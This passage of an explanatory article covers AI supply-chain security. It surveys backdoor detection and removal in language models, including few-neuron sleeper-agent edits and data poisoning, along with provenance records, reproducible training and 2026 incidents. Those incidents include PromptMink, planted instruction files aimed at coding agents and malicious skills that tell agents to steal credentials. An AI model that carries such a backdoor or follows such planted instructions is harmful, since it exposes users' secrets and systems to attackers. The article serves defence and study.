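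Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. With 10,000 triggered examples of a simple secret rule, the attacker's models distinguished triggers from other inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models with 85% to 93%. With a rule that is hard to learn, both sides' models stayed at about 50%, no better than guessing.

The defender needs examples of triggered inputs, though, and getting them is most of the problem. A company investigating an attack may have some in its logs, but a small firm that has just downloaded a checkpoint has none. In another experiment, Kaneko had the defender produce its own examples with an existing trigger-search tool. This worked well for simple triggers, but the defender needed more examples as the triggers became more complicated, and usually failed on the most complicated ones. The proof also doesn't cover attackers who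 change the weights directly.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A user may be able to remove a backdoor without detecting it. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

They illustrate the idea with a program that does addition and subtraction but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. (The numbers wrap around after a maximum, like hours on a clock.) To add x and y safely, you never ask for x + y. You pick a random number u, ask for x + u and y − u, and then ask for the sum of the two results:

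(x + u) + (y − u) = x + y

All three answers are right about 61% of the time, since 0.85³ ≈ 0.61. Repeating this 101 times with new random numbers and taking the majority answer gives the correct result about 99% of the time. An attacker who has sabotaged the program's answer for one particular pair gains very little, because the program almost never receives that pair.

This works because addition has a simple structure that lets the user rebuild one answer from several others. The proofs cover tasks whose right answers nearly follow certain kinds of simple function, such as a linear formula or a shallow decision tree. Nobody has a formula like that for fixing a bug, so the method doesn't help with the firm's coding agent. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that similar techniques could eventually work on real models.

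### How well do detectors work?

In 2020, IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, started a programme called TrojAI to develop detectors for backdoors, which it calls trojans. Research teams built the detectors, and separate evaluation teams tested them on models withheld from the research teams. The programme focused on finished models because many organisations, like the small firm, get a model without its training data. In 2022 it expanded to cover more types of AI and to remove backdoors as well as find them.

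The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main approaches. Weight analysis checks a model's weights for statistical oddities without running the model. It is fast, and it worked best on small models when the detector had a reference set of other models to compare with. It was much less effective on large models, because the traces of a backdoor were too small to stand out. Trigger inversion searches for an input that makes the model misbehave. It takes far more computing power but was arguably the most successful approach, especially as the models got bigger.

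Detectors that worked on image models often failed on language models, and adapting them took the teams a lot of work.

They also found triggers that nobody had planted. A model trained on photographs of cows in fields may learn to associate cows with grass, and an attacker can exploit this shortcut much like a deliberate backdoor. Finding a trigger therefore shows that a model has a weakness, but doesn't prove that anyone tampered with it. The difference may not matter much to the user, since both are worth fixing, but it matters a great deal to someone deciding whether to accuse a supplier.

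Reese and colleagues are most pessimistic about large language models. They call traditional detection methods obsolete and computationally infeasible for these models. There are too many possible inputs to check, and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation instead of a fixed phrase.

Weeks later, in February 2026, Microsoft announced a scanner for such models. It relies on backdoored models' tendency to memorise the examples that poisoned them. The scanner gets the model to reproduce fragments of its training data, picks out suspicious text, and checks whether each piece affects the model as a trigger would. For example, a trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and make its output unusually predictable. The scanner then produces a ranked list of likely triggers.

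The scanner also benefits because triggers are fuzzy. Microsoft found that an incomplete or corrupted trigger often works, and in some models a single token from it is enough. With the earlier example's vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, searching for a single token would reduce the possibilities from 10²⁵ to 100,000. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the original trigger could set off a backdoor.

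Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights, including clean models and models in which the researchers had planted backdoors. It says the scanner is effective and has a low rate of false alarms, but its announcement gives no figure for either. The scanner needs access to the weights and works best when the trigger always produces the same response. A backdoor that makes a model write insecure code in many different ways is harder to find, and the small firm should worry about that kind most.

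This probably explains most of the disagreement with TrojAI, since fixed phrases with fixed responses are the easier case and Reese and colleagues were worried about harder ones. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) provides some evidence for this. The researchers planted a backdoor triggered by a theme and a tone, then generated 512 pieces of text from the model without a prompt. Only one was related to the backdoor, and even that one wouldn't have activated it. The experiment tested whether the model would produce poisoned data unprompted, not the complete scanner, but the scanner can only rank text that the model produces.

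Even a low rate of false alarms would be a problem for a site that scans every model it hosts. Suppose 100 out of a million models have backdoors, and a scanner catches 90 of them but also flags 1% of the clean models. It would flag about 10,000 clean models along with the 90 bad ones. Microsoft's approach is more useful here than a detector that only gives a score, because it produces a list of suspected triggers that someone can test in prompts.

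### Edits to a handful of neurons

An attacker with access to a checkpoint can plant a backdoor in it without training it. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (November 2026) reported that editing fewer than ten neurons (small units inside the network) could turn a capable agent into a sleeper agent. The edited model behaves normally in standard safety evaluations but runs an attacker's command when a trigger appears, according to *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026). Microsoft had not seen anyone use the technique in a real attack. Two days later, *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) discussed how poisoned datasets and checkpoints can also lead coding agents to run an attacker's code.

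Microsoft found that frontier AI agents could spot suspicious changes in a model's weights when asked to look. This kind of inspection is new and may improve as the agents do, but reliable detection required comparing the weights with the originals. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the Microsoft researchers, said that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe."

If the original model is available, comparing the two is fairly informative, because legitimate fine-tuning changes the weights broadly, whereas these edits make large changes in a few places. Microsoft therefore recommends comparing every checkpoint with the model it supposedly came from, before using it and after each update.

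### Is ordinary code any easier to inspect?

Ordinary software would also fail a test that required perfect inspection. Mathematicians showed decades ago that no general procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will ever do a particular thing, such as delete a file. Thompson's sabotage was invisible to anyone reading the compiler's source, and a maintainer who had worked on xz for years missed the backdoor in it.

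Code is still easier to inspect than model weights in some ways. Honest programmers usually try to write code that other people can follow, so code that nobody can follow is suspicious, and a reviewer can reject it for that reason alone. Unreadable weights aren't evidence of sabotage, because the weights of a model nobody has tampered with are just as unreadable.

People who find a problem in code can also trace it to its cause and fix it, as Freund and Collin did with xz. Removing a backdoor from a model without damaging its normal performance is still an unsolved problem, and Reese and colleagues warn that defenders can't be certain they have removed everything. If the firm found a backdoor in its checkpoint, it would probably do best to throw the checkpoint away.

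Software engineers can also rebuild a program from its source and check that the result matches. As Cesarano and Monperrus explain, this doesn't work for training. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions slightly affects the total, and graphics chips don't always add in the same order. Over millions of steps, these differences accumulate, so running the same procedure twice produces different weights even without tampering, and a mismatch doesn't prove tampering. The firm can still compare its checkpoint with the maker's original, but if the original was poisoned, the two files will match.

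## Can anyone prove where a model or dataset came from?

If the firm's checkpoint matches the maker's original, the firm knows that nobody changed the files on the way. It must still rely on the maker's account of how the original was made. Good records could make up for this, as a batch number does for the pharmacist. How far they do depends on which records come with the checkpoint and how much each one establishes.

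### Four kinds of evidence for one checkpoint

The firm can start with hashes. A model usually consists of several files, including the weights, the settings and the vocabulary file used to split text into tokens, and the maker can publish a list with a hash for each. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from an industry group, the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends signing the whole list once instead of signing each file. It also recommends checking the signature again just before loading the model, since someone could alter the files after the download. If the firm does this, the site that hosts the model can't swap the files without the firm noticing.

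The maker of a model can use a build attestation to vouch that a particular training process produced the model's files from particular datasets. An AI bill of materials lists what went into the system, such as base models, datasets and packages.

CoSAI treats all such statements as claims by whoever signed them. The recipient decides whether to trust the signer, checks the signature, and then believes the contents. If a claim turns out to be false, the recipient can stop trusting that signer. This works well when someone discovers the falsehood, but a well-hidden backdoor may never be found.

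| Evidence | What it proves about the checkpoint | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | These are the files that the published hash describes | Who made them, and how |
| Signature | Someone with the maker's key approved exactly these files | Whether the maker was honest or the training data clean |
| Build attestation | The signer states that this process made the files from these inputs | Whether the statement is true, and whether the inputs were harmless |
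| AI bill of materials | The supplier says that these parts went in | Whether the list is complete, and what each part contains |

Now suppose the maker trained the model on a web crawl without knowing that a stranger had planted 250 poisoned documents in it. The hashes match, the signature is valid, and the attestation and bill of materials both correctly identify the crawl as training data, but the model has a backdoor. Even if the maker published a hash of every training document, the hashes would only show that nobody had altered the poisoned documents since the maker collected them.

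The records become more useful if somebody later finds the poison. A firm with a good bill of materials can look up whether its model was trained on that crawl, and Chuvakin similarly argues for recording which datasets and pretrained models went into each new model. But this only works if everyone upstream kept records too.

### Four gaps

Cesarano and Monperrus name four properties that AI supply chains lack: verifiability, versioning, observability and traceability. Two of them have more to do with keeping a system stable than with proving where its parts came from.

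Versioning means being able to pin a working combination of parts and go back to it later. Suppose the firm's fine-tuning produces an adapter, a small add-on file that works only with the exact checkpoint it was trained on. If the maker releases a new checkpoint under the same name, the adapter may load without an error and behave unpredictably, because no installer tracks which checkpoint it needs. Firms that rent a model over the internet have even less control. In 2023, GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers on one benchmark fell from 84% to 51% in three months. A firm that had tuned its prompts to the earlier behaviour would have had to tune them again.

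Observability means being able to notice that behaviour has changed and find out which part caused it. Cesarano and Monperrus describe a system that answers questions from a collection of documents and slowly gets worse. Its operators had rebuilt the document index, tightened a filter and edited the system prompt, all in the same two weeks. Nothing crashed, and the dashboards showed normal speed and error rates. Unless the operators had recorded which version of each part produced each answer, they would struggle to tell which change was responsible. They would have the same trouble if one of the changes had been an attack.

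Verifiability, which is closer to the question of origin, means that an outsider can establish that a component is what its maker claims without trusting the maker. Cesarano and Monperrus imagine an attacker who breaks into a legitimate training cluster and produces a backdoored checkpoint, which still gets a valid attestation. They argue that repeating the training on a clean cluster would not expose the attack, because no two runs give the same weights. SLSA and in-toto records would only move the firm's trust from the file to whoever signed the records.

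That argument depends on the claim that training is "inherently non-reproducible", which recent work puts in doubt.

### Can a training run be repeated exactly?

The main obstacle is the rounding problem from the previous section. If a computer keeps only three significant digits, the sum of 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004 depends on the order in which it adds them. From left to right, it rounds 1.004 to 1.00, and adding the last number gives 1.00 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and then 1.008, which rounds to 1.01. Real graphics chips keep more digits, but they split a long sum among thousands of parallel lanes and combine the results in an order that depends on the hardware.

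*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) lists several other sources of variation. Some chips round once when they multiply and then add, while others round twice. Some treat numbers extremely close to zero as zero. Different makes of chip produce different random numbers from the same starting value, and changing the number of chips usually changes the order in which the model sees its training text.

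They also distinguish deterministic runs from reproducible ones, which people often confuse. A deterministic run gives the same result every time on the same machines with the same software. A reproducible run, in their stricter sense, also gives the same result on different hardware, so an outsider can check it. PyTorch, the most widely used training software, has a deterministic mode. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), this mode guarantees identical results only for one release on one platform, and it stops with an error if an operation has no deterministic version.

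Large companies have made considerable progress on determinism because it helps them find bugs. If a training run goes wrong in its third week, engineers want to replay that moment and get the same failure. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, some of whom work at ByteDance, compare runs bit by bit for this purpose in *OpGuard*. The Chinese lab DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that it built deterministic versions of the core operations for its frontier models "with minimal performance overhead". It did this partly by giving each processor on a chip its own space for partial sums, then adding those sums in a fixed order.

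Determinism has caused larger slowdowns elsewhere. *DASH* (2026) reports that the deterministic mode of one widely used component can reduce its speed by up to 37.9%, although better scheduling recovers some of the loss. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), which looks mostly at running models rather than training them, reports that a first deterministic version reduced throughput by about 61.5%, and that another team soon brought the loss down to about 34%. It concludes that exact reproducibility is a "tractable engineering problem".

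The small firm still can't check DeepSeek's training, because it has neither the training data nor a matching cluster. Checking somebody else's run requires reproducibility in the stricter sense, which has been demonstrated on much smaller models. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) got identical results on three types of graphics chip by having the trainer record how certain numbers were rounded and share the record with the auditor. Its largest language model had 117 million weights, and the researchers only fine-tuned it.

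Donaghy and colleagues at the company Gensyn released Open-1B, a model with 1.61 billion weights, in September 2026. They trained it from scratch on 400 billion tokens, using 48 high-end graphics chips for about four weeks. The software does every sum in a fixed order on every supported device. Where chips differ, it makes them all behave like the least capable one. Each random number depends only on the starting value and the number's position in the sequence, and the order of the training text does not depend on the number of chips.

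To audit a step, you start from the model's state just before it and load the text assigned to that step. Your machine then does the calculations one after another, where the original run used 48 chips at once. If the hash of the result matches the published one, the step happened as declared. The run had 80,957 steps, so Donaghy and colleagues want many volunteers to share the work. At the speed they report, a single chip of the kind they used would need roughly 15 minutes to check a typical step. The whole run would take that chip about two and a half years, but a thousand such chips could finish in a day.

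Partial audits give much weaker assurance. If the trainer had slipped undisclosed text into a single step, checking 1,000 random steps would find it only about 1.2% of the time. With 50 tampered steps, the chance of finding at least one would rise to about 46%. Souly and colleagues suspect that a backdoor needs several updates on poisoned text, so an attack confined to one step may be unrealistic, but these odds are still a reason for the volunteers to aim to check every step. The volunteers also have to be honest, or somebody has to repeat their checks.

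Donaghy and colleagues report that their method takes about five times as long as ordinary, well-optimised training. On the full cluster, ordinary software processed 1.136 million tokens per second and theirs processed 217,500. The released run also hashed the model's state after every step, which reduced the speed to 169,400 and made the slowdown closer to seven times. They used 8-bit arithmetic to avoid an even bigger slowdown, and the model ended up somewhat worse at predicting text than an ordinary version trained on the same data. Because their budget was limited, the slowdown also meant they could train the model less. OLMo 2 1B, an open model of similar size trained on ten times as much text, averaged 61.5 on a standard set of ten tests, compared with 50.1 for Open-1B.

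So some models' training can be repeated exactly, but nobody can do this for almost every model that the firm might download. Donaghy and colleagues call theirs the first fully auditable open-source language model, and it is tiny by current standards. The audit also uses arithmetic software that Gensyn describes as proprietary, so auditors rely partly on the company's own tools to check its work. This may raise the same concern about trusting tools as Thompson's compiler.

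A more important limit for poisoning is that exact replay confirms which data a trainer used, but not whether that data is safe. It can expose a trainer who secretly added even a few hundred documents, which statistical checks might miss. But two-thirds of Open-1B's training mix came from a public collection of web pages, and the team relied on the filters that the makers of its four sources had already applied. If a stranger had planted 250 documents among the mix's 332 million, the audit would only confirm that the model had trained on them. Donaghy and colleagues go too far when they write that an auditor can be "absolutely certain which biases may be present". The auditor can be certain which data the model saw, but would still have to work out what the model learned from it.

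Developers who can't afford an exact replay have cheaper options. Cesarano and Monperrus suggest verifying each step separately. Cleaning the data and converting the finished file to another format can give identical results each time, so outsiders could check those steps by hash and rely on signed statements only for the training in between. They also mention hardware that signs a record of what it ran, and statistical tests of whether a second run lands close enough to the first. Neither yet exists at the scale of frontier training, and a statistical test could miss the small change that a backdoor needs.

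### A model with several parents

Traceability, the last of the four gaps, means being able to list everything that went into a component and everything others later made from it. Even if a trainer proves every step of one run, the firm's checkpoint may come from several runs by different organisations.

A fine-tuned model comes from an older checkpoint and a new dataset. In distillation, a smaller model is trained to imitate a larger one, so it depends on the larger model, the inputs given to that model, and whatever that model was trained on. Developers also merge models by averaging their weights, and the merged model inherits something from each. Someone may then compress the result and upload it under nearly the same name. If the firm's checkpoint has a history like this, the name on the download page identifies only the last person who worked on it.

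Ordinary software is easier to trace than a model, mainly because package managers need a roughly correct list of dependencies to install it. A model runs even when nobody has recorded its ancestors. Chuvakin adds that training often consists of improvised steps that no central configuration records, and that version control is less mature for datasets than for code. Cesarano and Monperrus attribute the difference to each program having a single parent, which seems overstated, since their own count of 11,508 packages shows how many ancestors a program can have.

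A dataset's recorded name may not identify the data. Some datasets, like those in Carlini and colleagues' study, are lists of web addresses, and the pictures at those addresses can change while the name stays the same. A hash for every item would reveal the change, but the trainer would have to compute and store billions of hashes. Developers also still disagree about how much detail a record should contain.

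Many companies also have reasons not to disclose how they built their models. Cesarano and Monperrus mention licences that forbid companies to disclose their data, training methods they regard as trade secrets, and the risk that disclosure will lead to lawsuits. Better record-keeping doesn't remove these reasons, so Cesarano and Monperrus suggest signed statements that reveal as little as possible, such as a confirmation that a model did not use a particular dataset. They think regulators or customers may have to insist on these statements.

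The dataset LAION-5B shows what happens without such records. It lists the web addresses of about five billion images, with their captions, and developers used it to train Stable Diffusion and other popular image generators. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory identified 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in the dataset. According to Cesarano and Monperrus, the observatory recommended that developers retire models trained on it and stop distributing them where feasible.

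Carrying this out required a list of those models, and nobody had one. Stable Diffusion's connection to the dataset was public, but other people had built a long line of models on top of it, and no software linked them back to LAION-5B. People already knew which dataset was bad and roughly what was wrong with it, so they didn't need to detect anything hidden in the weights, but they still couldn't list the models that had learned from it.

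### Models that scanners had already flagged

Warnings about individual models have the same problem. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (October 2026), Nguyen, Le and Babar traced 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security scanner had publicly flagged. They searched for the models' names in public code on GitHub, in packages and finished applications built from that code, and in records of which models were fine-tuned from which others.

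| Where flagged models turned up | Flagged models involved | How widely |
|---|---|---|
| Public code | 3,757 (22.1%) | 21,313 mentions in 5,040 projects |
| Projects that publish packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages |
| Bases for fine-tuning | 136 (0.8%) | 419 new models, downloaded 22,963 times |
| Applications hosted on Hugging Face | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 applications |

One flagged model, a sentiment classifier for text, had more than 655,000 downloads. It appeared in 449 code projects and 82 hosted applications, and people had fine-tuned it into 24 further models. Only four of the 24 had switched to the safer safetensors format. The warning stayed on the original model's page, and most of the new models had never been scanned.

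These figures show exposure, not harm. A mention in code doesn't prove that anyone loads the model, and the most frequently mentioned model was a dummy that Hugging Face provides for automated tests. But the search missed private code and programs that assemble a model's name as they run, so the true number of uses could well be higher.

Nguyen and colleagues then examined 1,156 Python files more closely. For the most common frameworks, they found 554 places where a file loaded a flagged model in a way that could be relevant to its flaw, and all but one lacked the relevant protection or had switched it off. None of the recurring code patterns they found verified where a model came from or checked its hash. Some companies may run these checks elsewhere, for example when they approve a model for internal use.

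The study mostly covered code inside model files and excluded data poisoning. If warnings about such code don't reach people who use a model's descendants, there is little reason to expect warnings about poisoned training data to reach them, since fewer tools scan for poisoning and fewer records mention it.

### Who signs models today

A common way to sign models arrived only recently. In April 2025, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny et al., 2025) announced a free tool that signs and verifies models of any size and format. The tool came from a working group of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), with leaders from Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer.

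NVIDIA, which makes most of the chips used for AI, has made the firmest commitment. Its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all of its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. These signatures cover only NVIDIA's models, and customers can use them to confirm that NVIDIA approved the files. CoSAI defines three levels of progress in signing, and signatures of this kind reach the first. The second level links a model's signature to those of the models and datasets it came from. The third adds detailed records of how the maker produced the model, in a form that software can check automatically.

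Google's model-sharing site, Kaggle, has also tried signing. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) lists Kaggle among the sites that have integrated the standard, but describes a prototype and an experiment. In the prototype, Kaggle automatically signs each model during upload, using the uploader's account, and records the event in a public log. Users could then tell a model uploaded by Meta from one uploaded by somebody pretending to be Meta.

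Hugging Face has long let people sign their uploads with the general-purpose tools that programmers use for code. But when *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) examined the site, Hugging Face did not publish its users' public keys, so outsiders couldn't easily check the signatures themselves and had to rely on the site's label marking a signature as valid.

Bills of materials are further behind. In July 2025, OpenSSF mentioned generating them only as a future plan. More than a year later, Nguyen and colleagues wrote that bills of materials "remain in infancy" as a way to record security and provenance.

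## Which real attacks used the model's trust, and which were ordinary malware?

In 2026, attackers tampered with many components that AI developers rely on, and news reports often presented the results as attacks on AI. One way to sort these incidents is to ask whether the attack would still have worked if the victim's model had ignored every false claim and planted instruction. If so, the attack did not depend on the model's trust, and the attacker deceived a person or a piece of software instead.

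| Incident | Date (2026) | Whom or what the attackers deceived | Would a sceptical model have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM package | 24 March | Installers that fetched the newest version | No |
| Miasma worm, Red Hat packages | 1 June | Installers and checks on origin | No |
| Microsoft code repository | 5 June | Programs that opened the folder | No |
| Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace | 29 October | Developers and the software that updated their extensions | No |
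| Fake MCP servers | Reported 26 November | The people who installed them | No |
| PromptMink packages | 28 February, reported 29 April | Apparently a coding agent | Possibly |
| Malicious skills | All year | People first, then sometimes the model | Sometimes |

### LiteLLM

LiteLLM gives programs a single way to use many language models. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious releases of it on PyPI, the main public registry for Python packages. The releases collected cloud keys, database passwords and other credentials from the machines that installed them. The AI company FutureSearch says it was the first to report the problem to PyPI (*litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)*, 2026).

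According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the attackers probably got in through Trivy, a tool that scans software for security flaws. LiteLLM ran Trivy as part of its release process, and somebody had apparently compromised the scanner. The attackers could use stolen credentials to upload files straight to PyPI and skip LiteLLM's normal build.

The old defences protected developers who had pinned an earlier version and anyone who installed LiteLLM from its public source code, which the attackers had not changed. The attack endangered anyone whose installer fetched the newest version that day, including people who had never heard of LiteLLM and got it through an agent framework or an MCP server.

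Accounts differ on how long the danger lasted. LiteLLM says the bad releases were available for about 40 minutes. NHS Digital's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise*, an alert for the English health service, gives times almost exactly three hours apart. LiteLLM's own advice covers anyone who installed the package in a window of more than five hours, so developers checking whether they were affected had good reason to ignore the 40-minute figure.

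### A worm with valid paperwork

In June, a worm (malware that spreads itself) called Miasma got past a stronger defence, the signed record of how a package was built. *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (Hartman, 2026) traces the worm to TeamPCP, a criminal group that had published its own attack toolkit the month before, so anyone could reuse it. On 1 June, somebody used a version of the toolkit to publish malicious releases of at least 32 Red Hat packages on npm, the main registry for JavaScript. Developers normally download those packages about 80,000 times a week in total.

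The attackers took over a Red Hat employee's GitHub account and used it to add their own steps to the company's automated build process, which then built the packages and attached SLSA attestations as usual. The attestations were valid and, in a narrow sense, true, because Red Hat's pipeline had produced those files. As with xz, the change came from an account with permission to make it.

Microsoft analysed the attack the next day, counted more than 90 malicious versions, and found that the worm could forge attestations for other packages as it spread. ITPro's *Developers urged to remain vigilant amid continued Miasma malware risks* quotes the package-hosting company Cloudsmith as saying that the registry's scanners could not tell the malicious releases from routine updates. A buyer who required attestations would therefore have accepted the malicious packages with more confidence than one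 who didn't know attestations existed.

Two days later, a variant reached 57 more packages in under two hours. One was the official development kit for Vapi, a platform for AI voice agents, which developers download over 408,000 times a month. Nobody has established who was behind either wave. Hartman reports that Microsoft and two security companies recognised TeamPCP's code but couldn't rule out a copycat, because TeamPCP had given the code away.

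### One infected repository, or 73?

On 5 June, an attacker made a malicious change to the public code repository for Durable Task, a Microsoft toolkit for long-running programs. StepSecurity, a company that protects build systems, found the change, which added configuration files that ran code when a developer opened the folder in a coding tool. The attacker used an account involved in an earlier attack on the same project. Hours later, GitHub disabled 73 Microsoft repositories within 105 seconds.

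OpenSourceMalware's *Miasma Blight Reaches Microsoft* lists 73 Microsoft repositories by name, but it establishes only that GitHub disabled them. It called the connection with Miasma circumstantial and said the cause might not be a worm. But Expert Insights' *Worm Hijacked Dozens of Microsoft’s GitHub Repos to Steal Credentials* (2026) reported that the worm had compromised all 73, and ITPro's article made a similar claim.

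Microsoft told Expert Insights that it had removed some repositories while it looked for malicious content, restored them all after review, and warned a small number of customers who might have downloaded something. There is good evidence that one repository was infected, but many of the other 72 may have gone offline only as a precaution.

Disabling the repositories as a precaution also stopped other companies' automatic software releases around the world, because one of the repositories contained a tool those companies relied on for those releases.

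Whichever program opened the folder ran the code, so the attack did not depend on a model reading or trusting the files. Several reports described it as an attack on AI coding tools because the files took effect in Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Cursor, but they also took effect in VS Code, an ordinary code editor.

### A genuine name on a false extension

Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, runs a marketplace for extensions. For about 11 hours on 29 October, the marketplace supplied an altered copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension. Cursor's *Security notice* says this affected at most 5,000 users. The extension tried to give the attackers lasting remote access to each machine. That step usually failed, partly because of mistakes in the attackers' code, but the extension still sent them details of the machine.

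Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* traces the attack to an access key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks, a company that runs AI models for other businesses. Cursor says Fireworks exposed the key. Rojas (2026), in *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential*, reports that the intruder then found another credential in Cursor's internal data and used it to place the altered copies directly in the storage behind the marketplace.

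A developer who checked the publisher's name would have seen Anthropic's, though Anthropic had done nothing wrong. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) quotes an Anthropic employee who said the company's own copies were clean. Comparing the download with one of those copies would have revealed the change, but few people do that for an update their editor offers.

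In a similar case in May, a poisoned version of Nx Console, another editor extension, had reached developers through automatic updates. Hartman reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA described it in an advisory that also covered the theft of about 3,800 of GitHub's internal repositories.

### MCP servers that never needed a tool call

The fake MCP servers that the security company Apiiro reported on 26 November 2026 installed malware as soon as the agent program launched them, without having to mislead the model. They claimed to connect agents to two cryptocurrency exchanges. In the Invariant Labs demonstration, by contrast, a malicious server's tool description misled the model.

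ThreatRoundup's *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Rob You* (2026), which summarises Apiiro's findings, points out that requiring approval for tool calls didn't protect users, because the malware didn't need a tool call to run. A model that refused every suspicious instruction wouldn't have helped either.

The attackers deceived the person who chose the server, mainly by faking popularity. Of the 1,319 accounts that had engaged with the attackers' projects on GitHub, 1,222 appeared to have been created in batches. One of the projects came first in 18 of Apiiro's 54 test searches. Most of the 36 active projects were trading bots and similar tools, and only two were MCP servers.

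The attackers' cryptocurrency wallets had received about $49,900 since February, but that sum covers the whole operation, not just the two servers. GitHub had removed 17 of the projects by the day of the report, and the attackers were still adding new ones two days later.

Straiker, an AI security company, described an earlier fake of the same kind. Attackers copied a genuine MCP server for the Oura fitness ring, listed invented people as contributors, and submitted the copy to public directories, where it appeared alongside legitimate servers.

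### PromptMink

PromptMink is the best-known case in which attackers apparently deceived a model. *Claude adds malware to crypto agent* (Pezo, 2026), written for the security company ReversingLabs, describes the attack. On 28 February 2026, somebody added a dependency to a public project, an agent that trades cryptocurrency automatically. The project's history lists Claude Opus as a co-author of the change. The dependency contained no malicious code, but it brought in a second package that stole secrets and could give the attackers access to users' wallets.

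ReversingLabs counted 60 packages and more than 300 versions in the campaign over seven months, and attributes them to Famous Chollima, a group linked to North Korea. When npm removed one of the harmful packages, the attackers replaced it but kept the clean-looking package in front of it, so they didn't have to build a reputation for a new one.

Pezo argues that the attackers' real targets were coding agents. The packages' documentation emphasized how well they did particular jobs, which is what an agent searching for a suitable package would look for. Pezo also found another apparent victim, a bot called Zora. In January, Zora announced on Moltbook, a site where AI agents post messages, that it had created a cryptocurrency token. It later explained that one of the campaign's packages had the function it needed.

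If Pezo is right, the model seems to have relied on a false description of what a package was for, and this wasn't prompt injection. The agents in the earlier experiments relied on false search results in much the same way. Human developers also choose packages by their documentation, but an attacker can't practice on a particular developer. They can test a description on the same commercial model that the victims use and rewrite it until the model picks the package.

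The evidence that the attackers were targeting AI agents is weaker than the headline implies, though. The co-author label shows that Claude helped to write the change, but the developer may have told it which package to use. Pezo also suggests in one place that agents "might have been" the real targets, but states in another that the packages fooled agents more successfully than people. Two known cases are too few to support that comparison, especially since a person who picks a bad package usually leaves no similar label.

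A more direct attempt came to light in October. According to *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools*, another security company, Forever Security, described an instruction file in a Downloads folder that was meant to make Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, install a malicious package. Unlike the PromptMink documentation, this file had no plausible purpose except to be read by an agent, so the intent is much clearer than in Pezo's case. But this doesn't show that Codex ever followed the instructions.

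### Skills, where the attacker may need both

A malicious skill is harder to classify because it can work in two ways. If it includes a harmful program that runs on its own, it is ordinary malware distributed as a skill. If its written instructions tell the agent to collect passwords and send them away, the attack works only if the model follows them. Either way, somebody has to install the skill, so the attacker usually has to deceive a person first.

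The security company Zenity Labs found a campaign of the second kind on skills.sh, a public directory of skills run by the web company Vercel. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reported it in August 2026. The attackers copied existing skills under similar names and left the copies harmless until they had many installs. They then added instructions for agents to collect credentials and send them out. This was a rug pull like the one in the WhatsApp demonstration, but it targeted real users.

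Zenity could not say how many people the attackers had robbed. One family of these skills had more than 1.7 million installs, but that total can count one person many times, and some of the installs may date from when the skills were harmless. Vercel and Microsoft removed the skills that Zenity had identified, but anyone who had already installed one still had to delete it.

The antivirus company ESET has published the broadest count, covering 900,000 skills in public directories (Palmer, 2026, *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools*). In the first half of 2026, the number it blocked as malicious grew from about 600 to over 3,000, and the number it considered suspicious grew from around 10,000 to over 25,000.

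Roughly one skill in 300 was malicious by ESET's standards, and perhaps one in 36 was suspicious. The growth is worrying, but it doesn't show that skills became more dangerous on average, because the total number of skills was probably also rising quickly. The count also combines traps for unwary users with tools that criminals download on purpose, which aren't supply-chain attacks on the criminals who use them.

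### When the agent does the shopping

In most of these cases, a person chose the component. As agents do more of the programming, they will increasingly choose packages themselves, and they have weaknesses in choosing them that people mostly don't share.

The oldest known weakness behind these attacks is that models invent package names. A model writing code predicts what a plausible program would contain, which may include a sensibly named package that doesn't exist. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, had 16 models write 576,000 pieces of code and checked every package against the public registries. At least 5.2% of the packages that commercial models recommended did not exist, and the average for openly available models was 21.7%.

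Attackers can exploit invented package names because models often repeat them. When Spracklen and colleagues reran prompts that had produced invented names, 43% of those names came back in all ten repeats. An attacker can find out which names a model tends to invent, register one, and wait for somebody to install it.

Those models are more than two years old, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to today's agents. An agent that runs the code it writes also gets an error when a package doesn't exist, and can try something else. Once an attacker registers the name, however, the installation succeeds and the agent no longer gets the error that would have revealed its mistake. Zenity found hundreds of reserved but empty package names that it believes somebody was keeping for future attacks, though TechRadar's report doesn't connect them with names that models invent.

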